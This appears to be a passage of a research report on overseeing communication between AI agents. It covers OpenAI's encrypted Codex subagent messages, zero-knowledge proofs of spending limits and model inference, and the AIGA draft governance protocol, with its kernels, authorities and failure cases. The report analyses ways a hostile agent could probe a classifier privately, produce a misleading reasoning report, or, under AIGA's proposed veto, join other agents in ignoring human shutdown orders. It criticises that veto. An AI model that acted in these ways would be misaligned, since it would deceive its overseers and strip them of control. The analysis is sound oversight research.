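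The change is confirmed, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI gave no reason for it. The three motives below are therefore guesses. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may want to stop rivals from training their models on the instructions, or may be extending a privacy practice, since its service already encrypts intermediate states to avoid storing them as plain text. Vaughan thinks OpenAI probably wanted to prevent attackers from tricking a subagent into revealing its instructions.

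Ignat Remizov, the technology chief of a payment company, reported the loss on 13 June in *Regression*, a bug report on the public site for Codex's code. He proposed that the subagent still receive ciphertext while Codex keeps a readable copy for the developer, and he wrote a modified version of Codex that does this. The change would restore readability with few drawbacks, but if the main agent's model supplies the copy as a separate text, as the design appears to require, a developer has no proof that it matches the encrypted instruction. OpenAI could provide that proof because it sees both.

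Vaughan's accounts of OpenAI's response differ slightly. On 25 July he wrote that an OpenAI contributor had said the protocol was still under development and declined the request. Two days later he wrote that there had been no official response, and the report was still open.

OpenAI was still encrypting messages between agents in November 2026, at least in its service for developers who build their own products. Its guide to running several agents there, a feature still in beta, described the messages as encrypted, with the sender and recipient visible. The guide covers newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but doesn't establish how Codex itself now handles these messages. Developers can still see a subagent's calls to tools they have defined, because their own software has to run those calls. In the pump example, the company would see the query to the freight firm but not the instruction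 that led to it.

None of the four arrangements would help the company without OpenAI's cooperation. An inspector on the company's machine or a gateway would receive only ciphertext, because the plain text exists only on OpenAI's servers. An extra or escrowed key would work only if OpenAI agreed to encrypt to it. For now, a company that has to know what its agents tell each other can choose a model that leaves the instructions readable, or ask the main agent to write them down, though it may not do so accurately.

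## Proving that a hidden message obeys a rule

All four arrangements let an overseer check the pump offer by giving somebody its text. But an overseer who only wants to enforce a spending limit just needs reliable confirmation that the total is within it. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this, because it proves that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

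### Staying under $25,000

Suppose the purchasing manager has authorised the buyer's agent to spend up to $25,000 on an order. The offer of 500 pumps at $40 each comes to $20,000. The agent's software has to prove to the overseer's gateway that the offer is within the limit, without revealing the quantity or the price.

1. The software makes a commitment. It picks a long random number *r* and sends the gateway H(500, 40, *r*). The gateway can't work out the numbers from this hash, and the software can't exchange them for others later.
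2. Both sides fix the statement: "The sender knows a quantity *q*, a price *p* and a number *r* that produce this hash, and *q* × *p* is at most 25,000."
3. The software computes a proof from the statement and the hidden numbers, and sends it.
4. The gateway checks the proof against the statement and the hash, and gets yes or no.

For step 3, the statement has to consist of equations that use only addition and multiplication. "At most" is not an equation, so the software sets *d* = 25,000 − *q* × *p* and shows that *d* is not negative by writing it in binary:

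*d* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 16,384*b*₁₄
*b*ᵢ × (*b*ᵢ − 1) = 0 for each digit

The second line holds only if each digit is 0 or 1. Fifteen binary digits can express any whole number from 0 to 32,767, including the 5,000 left over here, but no negative number.

The software then combines the equations into one polynomial that equals zero everywhere only if they all hold, and the gateway tests it at a random point. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero at only a tiny fraction of the possible points, so a false statement almost never passes. Extra random values in the proof hide *q*, *p* and *r*.

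The gateway still has to trust that the equations express the rule correctly, and this is easy to get wrong. Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so an enormous product can wrap round to a small number. Unless further equations limit *q* and *p*, an order far over the limit could pass. The proof also doesn't show who chose the figure of $25,000, so the gateway needs the manager's signature on it. And the proof covers only one offer, so a limit on the day's spending would need a running total.

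Some proof systems also require someone to first generate public parameters from secret random values, and anyone who kept those values could forge proofs. Newer systems avoid this setup. Many systems rely on mathematics that a large quantum computer would break, although *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes proof systems built only on hashes as plausibly safe.

### Networks that refuse traffic without a proof

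The gateway also has to know that the hash belongs to the offer the agent sends. Otherwise the software could prove something about a $40 price and encrypt a $400 offer. Grubbs, Arun and colleagues solved this problem for ordinary TLS connections in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022). A middlebox is a device on the network path that inspects or filters traffic, as the gateway does. One of their examples is a network that must block adult websites even though browsers can now encrypt their requests for a site's address.

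When a computer joins such a network, it downloads the rules. It opens a TLS connection to an outside server as usual, encrypts its message, and sends the middlebox the ciphertext with a proof that the hidden text obeys the rules. The middlebox forwards the ciphertext if the proof is valid and drops it otherwise. The server needs no changes, and its operator doesn't have to know about the scheme.

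A TLS ciphertext can decrypt to different texts under different keys, so it does not by itself commit the sender to one text. Grubbs and colleagues noticed that the connection's opening messages, which the middlebox also receives, determine the key. Their proof therefore shows that the key matches those messages, that the ciphertext decrypts to the text under that key, and that the text obeys the rule.

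On a good processor, creating a proof for a new connection took about 14 seconds, and each later proof took 3 to 8 seconds. Checking a 128-byte proof took only 2 to 5 milliseconds. The sender also had to store hundreds of megabytes of parameters.

*Zombie*, a system that Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues presented in 2024, cut the delay to about 400 milliseconds for a 255-byte address request. Much of the encryption work in TLS doesn't depend on the message, so the sender can prove that part while idle, which reduces the delay to about 250 milliseconds. An unfiltered request takes about 20 milliseconds. The proofs grew to about 30 kilobytes, but the sender sends them only to the middlebox.

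The middlebox can also forward a message immediately and demand the proof afterwards. This removes the delay but no longer strictly enforces the rule, because the supplier may accept a forbidden offer before the middlebox detects that the proof is missing. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middlebox hold back the server's reply until the proof passes.

A proof about the pump offer would probably take about as much computation as one about an address request of the same length. More than two-thirds of the equations in *Zombie*'s proof dealt with decryption, and the spending limit would add only a few dozen, plus some to find the quantity and price in the text. Half a second is short compared with the time a language model takes to write the offer. The middlebox could check at most 380 requests a second in batches of 64, or roughly 80 without batches. The unbatched rate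 is far too low for all the packets on a busy network, but it comes to about seven million short messages a day.

Longer messages are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues tested a set of Microsoft's rules for detecting bank account, passport and similar numbers. Proving that a 100-byte message obeyed the rules took 0.2 seconds, while a 2,000-byte message, about a page of text, took 6.4 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory. Their system also requires the rules to be public and to apply to one packet at a time, so it couldn't enforce the daily spending limit.

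Grubbs and colleagues deliberately let advanced users bypass the filter about as easily as they can bypass ordinary filtering, because they don't want to build a censorship tool. That makes sense for people on a school network. An overseer of agents would want stronger guarantees, and would have to get them by controlling the machines rather than from the proof.

### Proving which model produced an output

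An overseer may also want proof that an approved model wrote a message, or that an approved classifier (a model that sorts messages into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden") let it through. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights. The proof then shows that the model with those weights produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights.

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Many proof systems check these sums with the sumcheck protocol. For example, a prover might claim that the values of *h*(*x*, *y*) = 3*x* + 2*y* + *xy* at the four points where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1 add up to 11.

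1. The prover sends *g*(*x*) = *h*(*x*, 0) + *h*(*x*, 1) = 7*x* + 2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 2 + 9 = 11, picks a random number, say 5, and computes *g*(5) = 37.
2. The prover sends *k*(*y*) = *h*(5, *y*) = 7*y* + 15. The verifier checks that *k*(0) + *k*(1) = 15 + 22 = 37, picks another random number, say 4, and computes *k*(4) = 43.
3. The verifier checks that *h*(5, 4) is also 43.

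A prover who claimed 12 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at the random point, and the error would carry through to step 3. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Real systems work with much larger numbers and add random masks so that the prover's messages reveal nothing.

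Other operations in a model don't reduce to addition and multiplication. For those, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table that both sides fixed beforehand.

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a 192-core machine. It processed 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in 0.095 seconds. Proving the result with a system called zkGPT took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long, and used 240 gigabytes of memory. Their own method splits the proof into parts that run in parallel, which makes it up to 6.84 times faster. Even with the maximum speedup, proving the result would take about 230 times as long as running the model.

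Results for other systems vary widely. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a model separately. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of an older system, zkLLM. The figures come from different machines and settings, so they show only rough magnitudes.

| Proof system | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
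| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 147.7 s for 64 tokens | not given | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34–0.47 s per token | not given | Xia and colleagues |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | about 0.30 s per token | not given | Xia and colleagues |
| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | about 14 min (projected) | about 83 kB | Wang |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 s | 183 kB | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
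| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 200 kB | Xia and colleagues |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 s per token | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Xia and colleagues, from the vendor's blog |

At the speed in the last row, 0.019 seconds per token, a company could prove about 53 tokens of a medium-sized model's output every second on a single AI chip, much faster than people read. Xia and colleagues point out that the claim comes from a company's blog and has not been peer-reviewed. If independent tests confirm it, the computation these proofs require will be a much weaker objection to using them. As of September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still rated the technique as "Requires R&D" for the largest models and found that none of the four vendors it examined sold it.

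*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also describes a method that needs less computation. The company commits to every intermediate value of the run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, and then opens only the values along one path through the network. The proof is much larger, about 3.4 megabytes, and reveals the weights on that path. Checking one path can also miss a change elsewhere, so this method seems better suited to repeated spot checks than to guaranteeing every message.

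Xia and colleagues warn that a valid proof of inference doesn't show that a large model ran, because a provider can choose weights that make a nominally large model do only trivial computation. The overseer therefore needs a commitment to the exact weights that somebody has tested. The proof also usually covers a version of the model with its numbers rounded to integers, so tests of the ordinary version may not fully apply.

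The gateway could compute on the encrypted offer instead of demanding a proof. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, but *Patterns and Interactions in Network Security* (2019) described it as orders of magnitude too slow for network filtering. The same work describes BlindBox, a narrower scheme that searches encrypted traffic for forbidden keywords. The sender transmits each text twice, once through TLS and once in a searchable form, and the server has to check that the two match, so both companies would have to support BlindBox. According to Wang, computing on encrypted data hides the input but gives an outside auditor no evidence of which model ran. An overseer who wanted to use a classifier on hidden offers would also need that evidence.

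### Exact rules and rules about meaning

The $25,000 limit suits a proof because it is an exact condition. Rules about who receives a message, what format it has and which permission covers it are exact too. Nobody knows how to write "do not deceive the supplier" as equations. A designer can at best train a classifier to recognise deception and prove what the classifier returned.

| Rule | What a proof can establish | What it leaves open |
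|---|---|---|
| Spend at most $25,000 | Quantity × price is at most 25,000 | Whether the company needs the pumps |
| Write only to approved suppliers | The recipient is on the list | Whether the list is sensible |
| Use the standard order form | Every field is present and well formed | Whether the entries are true |
| Make only authorised offers | The manager's signature covers this offer | Whether she understood it |
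| Do not deceive the supplier | A certain classifier returned "honest" | Whether the offer is honest |
| Do not help to plan harm | A certain classifier returned "harmless" | Whether the message is harmless |

The proof settles whether the message obeys the rule in the first four rows, but not in the last two, where a fallible classifier replaces the rule. Stronger cryptography would make the classifier's answer harder to forge but no more likely to be right, and even a small error rate produces many mistakes over millions of messages.

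Proving that the classifier approved a message still has some value, because the buyer's company couldn't skip the classifier, replace it with a more lenient one or invent its answer. But on the machine that Sanjaya and colleagues used, proving the verdict of a classifier the size of GPT-2 on a 64-token message would take about two and a half minutes, not counting the time to prove the decryption. For an overseer who accepts trusted hardware, running the classifier in an enclave would provide similar assurance with much less computation.

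Proofs may also make a classifier easier to fool. The sender has to run the classifier to produce the proof, so a hostile agent could learn in private which messages pass. A spending limit doesn't have this weakness, since an agent that knows the limit can only pass by staying within it.

### What the Aegis Protocol proves

*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs for agents in general. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity, sign and encrypt its messages with quantum-resistant methods, and prove that each action complies with policy.

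Their example is a rule about which data an agent may log. The agent has a clearance from 1 to 4, the data have a classification from 1 to 4, and the clearance minus the classification must be at least 0. This is an exact rule of the same form as the spending limit, but somebody still has to decide whether a document deserves a 2 or a 4, and the proof does not check that decision. Both numbers in this example are public, and the listed conditions use nothing else, so a gateway could do the subtraction itself, without any proof.

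Aegis exists only as a simulation. Adapala and Alugubelly tried to include a real cryptographic library but gave up because it would not build reliably. They modelled up to 1,000 agents and drew each proof time from a distribution calibrated to published benchmarks, so their median proof time of 2.79 seconds is an assumption rather than a measurement. None of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the simulation contained no real cryptography to break, and the attackers never changed their approach.

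The protocol is meant to prevent "excessive agency", which usually means that an agent does more than it should. Adapala and Alugubelly's formal definition is much narrower. An attacker wins only by getting the verifier to accept a proof of a false statement, so an agent that causes harm while obeying every written rule does not count as a failure. They acknowledge that a mistake in the equations could create a loophole, and they list no protection within the protocol against colluding agents.

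## One protocol assembled, with its costs and points of failure

Registers, logs, attestation and encryption each provide part of the oversight. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), an IETF draft, combines most of them in one design and adds an authority that can refuse an agent's action before it happens.

AIGA is an informational draft by one person, Aylward, and the IETF never endorsed it. It was due to expire on 30 July 2026, and the IETF's directory of current drafts listed nothing under his name on 18 November, so it has evidently lapsed without a successor from him. The draft contains no implementation or measurements, but it explains how the parts would fit together, so it is useful for working out what burdens one protocol for all agents would impose and where it could fail.

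### Tiers, authorities and the quarantine list

Each AIGA agent has two parts. One is the model and its task-specific software, which Aylward treats as untrusted. The other is the kernel, a reference monitor that the agent is not supposed to be able to modify. The kernel intercepts operations such as running code, using the network and changing files, applies the rules to them, keeps the log and can shut the agent down.

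Regional authorities, for example one each for North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, certify agents and rule on their requests. At regular check-ins, the kernel sends its authority fresh attestation evidence. The authority returns a "liveness token", a short-lived signed statement that others can check before they deal with the agent. The rules depend on the agent's risk tier:

| Tier | Examples | Protection of the kernel | Approval of actions | Check-in | Longest time offline |
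|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, minimal | Chatbots, filters | Software only | None, audit afterwards | Every 24 hours | Unlimited |
| T1, low | Coding assistants | Software only, plus audit | Within 5 s, in the background | Hourly | Unlimited |
| T2, medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified hardware or an enclave | Within 1 s, in the background | Every 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| T3, high | Critical infrastructure, human-level AI | Several enclaves and a hardware security module | Within 100 ms, the action waits | Continuous | 5 minutes |
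| T4, restricted | Weapons, export-controlled AI | Air gap and control by several parties | A person decides | Real time | None |

A hardware security module is a device that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. Aylward calls the table illustrative and adjustable, and some of it needs to change. For example, an air gap normally means that a machine has no network connection, which is hard to reconcile with real-time check-ins and a ban on working offline.

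If an agent repeatedly breaks the rules or its kernel fails an integrity check, the authority can put it on a quarantine list. A new signed version of the list appears every 15 minutes, and an agent that sends 1,000 messages a day would send about ten between versions. Once an agent is listed, cloud companies should refuse to serve it and internet providers should block its traffic, if such blocking is feasible at all.

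### One high-risk action

Suppose the 500 pumps went to a water company, where another agent runs a town's pumping station. The station is critical infrastructure, so the agent is in T3. Its next planned action is to stop the main pump.

1. The agent's software issues the stop command. The kernel intercepts it before it reaches the pump.
2. The kernel looks for a stored rule that already allows the command. If it finds one, the command goes ahead at once.
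3. Otherwise, the kernel sends the regional authority the proposed action, its context and the agent's own assessment of the risk. The command waits.
4. The authority compares the request with its policies and gives it a risk score. If the risk is high, at least one other region has to agree, and the authority may pass the request to human reviewers.
5. The authority answers "allow", "deny" or "defer to human".
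6. The kernel releases or blocks the command. It records the action and the decision in a hash-chained log and signs the entry.

The regions publish the Merkle roots of their audit logs every hour and check each other's, much as witnesses do for a transparency log.

This procedure can stop the command in time, which a protocol that only logs messages cannot do, as long as the command has to pass through the kernel. The kernel can also inspect a message before the agent encrypts it. But Aylward requires log entries to contain only the action, its context, the method of authorisation and the result, so an auditor might learn that the purchasing agent sent an offer without learning the price.

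The messages between the kernel and the authority are also weak evidence. Apart from the opening handshake, they are authenticated only by a check value computed with a shared key, as in MAGIQ, so either side could have made them up. If the authority later denied that it had allowed the pump to stop, the signed log entry would prove only what the kernel had recorded. If the authority signed each approval, its signature could settle such disputes.

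### Honest reports, offline agents and the agents' veto

For T3 and T4, the authority can demand a report on the agent's reasoning. Attestation can show that approved software on a genuine chip produced this report. It can't show that the report is "an honest reflection of the agent's cognitive process", which Aylward writes that it proves in hardware. If the model explains the stopped pump as routine maintenance when something else led to the decision, the hardware's signature is still valid. A report limited to what the kernel had observed, such as the model's inputs and tool calls, would be easier to defend.

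Agents in T0 and T1 may work offline indefinitely and upload their logs when they reconnect. This is reasonable for a spam filter, but T1 also includes coding assistants, some of which can run commands on the user's machine, and the authority could not order one of them to stop while it was offline. The hourly check-in therefore does little to constrain these agents. These tiers also lack protected hardware, so the authority has to rely on the kernel's own report of its code. Elsewhere, Aylward lists an unreachable authority as a trigger for automatic shutdown, but he doesn't explain how this fits with unlimited offline work.

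His most unusual idea is a veto for agents in the top two tiers. He worries that someone might hack an authority or compel it by law to issue a harmful order, such as shutting down a hospital. If the agents' internal policy classifies a validly signed order as abnormal, they vote on it. If more than 75% reject it, the whole fleet ignores it, enters a restricted mode and alerts a human review board.

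This would help if criminals had taken control of the authority. But an order to shut down a whole fleet already needs signatures from several regions, so the agents could overrule a decision that several authorities had made together, even in an emergency, when people most need the order to work. The votes also aren't independent. If 80 of 100 agents use the same model, one flaw in that model could decide the outcome without anyone stealing a key.

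The restricted mode limits the damage because it allows the agents little beyond pre-approved safe operations and communication with the authority, but a system that people have ordered to shut down still stays on. Giving the veto to the hospital's own staff would leave the decision with people and guard against a captured authority almost as well, though more slowly.

### Signatures larger than the messages

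If a million agents each send 1,000 messages a day, averaging 2 kB each, they produce a billion messages, or 2 TB of text, every day. Ed25519, a widely used signature method, adds 64 bytes to each message. A large quantum computer could break it, so AIGA combines it with ML-DSA-65, one of three versions of the method in NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*. An ML-DSA-65 signature is 3,309 bytes, according to Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA*, so it would be larger than the average message.

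| Method | Bytes per signature | Added per day | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 | 64 GB | 3% |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 2.4 TB | 121% |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 3.3 TB | 165% |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 4.6 TB | 231% |
| Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65, as in AIGA | 3,373 | 3.4 TB | 169% |
| The same pair, once per 1,000 messages | 3,373 | 3.4 GB | 0.2% |

With AIGA's pair on every message, a year's record would take about 2,000 TB. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing it would cost roughly $39,000 a month, or 4 cents per agent, which is hardly an obstacle.

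Large signatures are a bigger problem when two agents first connect, because the certificates have to arrive before the agents can exchange anything. Ristic (2026), in *Why post-quantum signatures are breaking TLS handshake limits*, points out that a chain of ML-DSA certificates exceeds 14.5 kB, about as much as a server normally sends before it waits for a reply, so the connection needs at least one extra round trip. There is no obvious better method. Cloudflare's *ML-DSA will have to do* compares Ed25519 with quantum-resistant alternatives and finds that Ed25519 is the best on almost every measure except resistance to quantum computers.

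In the last row of the table, each agent saves space by putting its 1,000 daily messages into a Merkle tree and signing only the root. Checking a single message then requires the signed root and an inclusion proof of about ten hashes. Cloudflare and its partners propose a similar method for web certificates. *Google's Merkle Tree (MTC) Gambit to Quantum-Proof HTTPS* reports that Google's version (2026) could shrink the authentication data for a connection from about 14,700 bytes to as little as 736. Daily batches are too slow for offers when a supplier has to answer the same morning, because a message has no signature until its batch is complete.

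AIGA instead saves space by having the agent and the authority sign the handshake with both methods and then attach only a 48-byte check value to each message. The log still contains the large signatures, because the kernel signs every entry.

### Waiting for permission

If the pumping agent needs 200 approvals in a row and each takes 100 ms, it waits 20 seconds. SAGA added less than a fifth of a second to a whole task because its agents went back to the Provider only once every ten requests. Stored rules would similarly reduce AIGA's delay. If they covered 90% of the actions, the agent would need only 20 approvals and wait 2 seconds, but the authority would learn of the other 180 actions only from the log.

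The 100 ms limit is also hard to reconcile with the rule that a second region must approve high-risk actions. Frankfurt and Tokyo are about 9,300 km apart, and light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second. A round trip would take 93 ms along a perfectly straight cable, and real cables are longer. Two neighbouring regions could meet the limit, but they would be more likely to share a power failure or a legal system.

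A parallel draft, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Architecture (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026), proposes resuming earlier sessions to speed up frequent transactions. Sardar and colleagues forbid this in their version of attested TLS, so AIGA would need some other way to tie the evidence to the resumed session.

Human review would probably be the largest expense. One of Aylward's sample rules sends every transaction above $1,000 to a finance review board, including the $20,000 pump order. If the authorities referred only one in 10,000 of the billion daily messages to people, there would be 100,000 cases a day. At five minutes per case, that would occupy about 1,040 reviewers for eight hours each. If three people had to approve each case, it would take more than 3,000 reviewers.

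For software updates, Aylward tries to reduce this load with a council of five AI reviewers. Three "low-risk" verdicts are enough to approve an update automatically, but a single "high-risk" verdict sends it to people. He doesn't say which rule applies when the council splits three to two.

### When the authority fails

An authority that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During an outage, AIGA's agents switch to another region, but they work in restricted mode there, and a T3 agent that can't reach any authority must enter that mode within five minutes. The town needs water during those nine hours, so somebody has to decide beforehand that pumping counts as a safe operation. A longer list of safe operations makes an outage less harmful but gives the authority less control on ordinary days.

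A government could order the authority on its territory to approve actions by the government's own agents or to refuse a foreign company's. The approvals would come from the real authority with valid check values, so no cryptographic check would reveal the pressure. AIGA offers some protection by requiring more than one region for high-risk approvals and fleet-wide shutdowns, but a single region decides on ordinary requests. All regions also depend on one root key, which certifies the authorities. Aylward keeps that key offline but doesn't say who would hold it or in which country.

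A flaw in the kernel software could affect every agent that runs it. The two kinds of protected hardware that T3 agents need wouldn't prevent this, because both would attest the same faulty program. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AIGA's updates go out in stages, which should catch many such errors early. But Aylward both forbids any change to the kernel and lists kernel updates as a type of update. The kernel's flaws are permanent if nobody can change it, and if updates are allowed, the key that signs them becomes another single point of failure.

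### DigiNotar, 2011

Browsers around the world trusted DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstruct how an intruder took control of it:

- On 17 June 2011, the intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers.
- On 1 July, the intruder reached the separate part of the network that held the certificate servers, which had no direct connection to the internet.
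- On 10 July, the intruder issued the first false certificate.
- On 19 July, DigiNotar detected the break-in. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.
- On 28 August, a false certificate for Google's domains appeared in public. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

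DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module. Whenever a key was active, the intruder could use a compromised server to have the module sign certificates with it, without copying the key. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs that some keys had been active during the break-in. AIGA's regional authorities would face a similar risk, because they have to keep their modules online to answer requests within 100 ms.

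The logs were of limited help because DigiNotar generally kept them on the servers the intruder controlled, and the investigators found evidence of tampering. They identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, since the absence of suspicious entries no longer proved that there were none. Regular audits hadn't prevented any of this. An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

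De Tomas Colatin records in *DigiNotar (2011)* that software makers stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates and that the company went bankrupt. The loss of trust also affected Dutch government services that relied on the certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues write that the effects of revoking a certificate depended on how it was used, so someone had to weigh them case by case.

The web survived because websites could switch to other certificate authorities. If every agent depended on one root key, withdrawing trust from it would cut off the pumping station and the hospital along with everyone else. An overseer who learned that an intruder had used the key would have to either tolerate a compromised root or stop the agents. Unlike the web of 2011, AIGA publishes all certificates in a transparency log, so a false one should be found sooner if somebody is watching for it.

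### Spreading the trust

A federation can require several authorities to agree before an approval counts. This illustration assumes that an intruder has a 1% chance per year of taking over any given authority, that each authority is available 99.9% of the time, and that all failures are independent.

| A valid approval needs | Chance per year that intruders control enough authorities | Time per year without approvals |
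|---|---|---|
| The only authority | 1% | 8.8 hours |
| Any one of three | 3% | Less than a second |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 1.6 minutes |
| All three | 0.0001% | 26 hours |

The second row resembles the web, where in 2011 almost any certificate authority could issue a certificate for any domain. The low risk for two out of three in the third row depends on the assumption that the authorities fail independently. If half of each authority's 1% risk comes from flaws in software they all use, the risk in that row rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%. To avoid this, the authorities would need separately written software, different hosting companies and staff who don't share passwords or managers. That means paying for much of the system three times and testing that the versions make the same decisions. The authorities would also have to agree on which actions are risky, and getting governments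 to agree may be harder than getting the computers to.

Threshold signatures split a signing key much as escrow holders can split a decryption key. If signing with the root key required any three of five organisations, an intruder would have to compromise three of them. DigiNotar would have gained little by splitting its keys among its own eight certificate servers, because the intruder controlled them all.

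AIGA's human review board uses separate signatures instead, for example from three of five people. Three signatures together take up about 10 kB, while a threshold signature is normally no larger than one signature. However, separate signatures show an investigator who approved the action, which a threshold signature usually doesn't. ML-DSA keys are also awkward to split. As NIST explains, the signer computes a candidate signature and, if certain values fall outside a permitted range, discards it and starts again. The holders of a split key have to go through this process together without revealing their shares.

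Cryptographic algorithms can fail, so a protocol meant to last should allow for replacing them. AIGA plans a public registry of algorithm identifiers, and its paired signatures remain secure as long as one of the two methods does. During a changeover, machines have to support both the old and new methods, and an attacker may try to make them use the weaker one. Somebody also has to timestamp the old logs under the new method before the old one is broken, or their signatures will lose much of their value as evidence. For speed, AIGA refreshes its session keys after the handshake with a form of Diffie–Hellman that a large quantum computer could break. Later refreshes would not keep out an attacker who had such a computer and a copy of the current keys.

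The draft *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026) proposes replaceable parts on a larger scale. It divides accountability into separate questions, such as whether an agent had permission to act and which person authorised the action, and answers each with an independently verifiable specification. In principle, a company could replace a faulty part without rebuilding the rest, and no single authority would have to answer every question. The investigator would then have to establish that the separate answers concern the same stopped pump. AIGA makes this easier by recording the action and the decision in one log entry.

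## Agents and channels outside the protocol

AIGA's authority can prevent an agent from stopping a town's main pump only because the kernel on the agent's machine requests permission first. An agent without the kernel can act without that request being sent. A protocol is a set of message formats and steps, and if a program doesn't follow them, the worst consequence is that programs that do won't communicate with it. Two agents that don't follow the protocol can still communicate through an ordinary TLS connection, email or a shared document.

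To make the protocol compulsory, somebody has to control something every agent needs: a model to write its text, a machine to run on or a network to reach other agents. Whoever owns these can set conditions on their use.

### Six places to make the protocol compulsory

| Place | Agents it reaches | Agents it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's interface | Those whose model runs on the provider's servers | Those that use a downloaded model | A few AI companies |
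| Company gateway | Those on the company's network, if it has no other way out | Other companies' agents, and those on employees' own devices | The company |
| Operating system | Those on any machine with the required version | Those on machines whose owners install something else | The system's maker and the machine's administrator |
| Cloud host | Those on rented servers | Those on machines their operator owns | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller hosts |
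| Internet provider | Those whose messages cross its network | Those that talk within one building or data centre | Thousands of companies, each under national law |
| AI chip | Those whose model runs on a chip with the required function | Those on older chips, other makers' chips or ordinary processors | A few chipmakers, and governments that control exports |

The model provider sees the most, because everything the model reads and writes passes through its servers. It could check the offer of 500 pumps before the runtime receives it, and it could refuse to serve any runtime that doesn't use the protocol. But it can't tell whether the runtime sends the offer unchanged, and it never sees messages that the runtime sends without calling the model. A provider may also have different goals from the overseer, as OpenAI showed when it encrypted the instructions between Codex agents.

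An operating system can oversee agents whatever model they use, because every program has to go through it to open a file or a network connection. However, it can't easily distinguish agents from the hundreds of other programs on a machine, and the machine's owner can install a different operating system.

Cloud hosts know who their customers are and can switch off their machines. The US government already uses hosts to control access to advanced chips. Commerce Department rules on remote access to these chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Chinese firms have been renting computing power in other countries instead of buying restricted chips, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would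 give the department authority to regulate such rentals. These measures determine who may rent a chip but don't cover what a customer's agents write to each other. A customer who runs the agents in an enclave also hides their messages from the host.

A company that rents its model and servers has to satisfy both the model provider and the server host. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home deals with neither, and also chooses the operating system and the gateway, if there is one. The protocol could then be enforced only through the internet provider or the chip.

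### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a runtime with the protocol built in, but the weights work equally well with a different runtime. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the release of such models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can remove the safeguards, share copies and run the models on systems that nobody else controls.

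AISI also lists benefits of open-weight models: users can keep their data away from the provider, and they can build on a model that the provider can't change or shut down. A clinic might choose an open-weight model for these reasons, to protect its patients' test results. But because the clinic wouldn't depend on a provider, providers couldn't enforce rules on its agents.

This gap in coverage matters more because open models are not much weaker than closed ones. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

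A newer estimate of the lag is slightly lower for the best open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real lag is longer.

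The lag also depends on the skill. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at the upper end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

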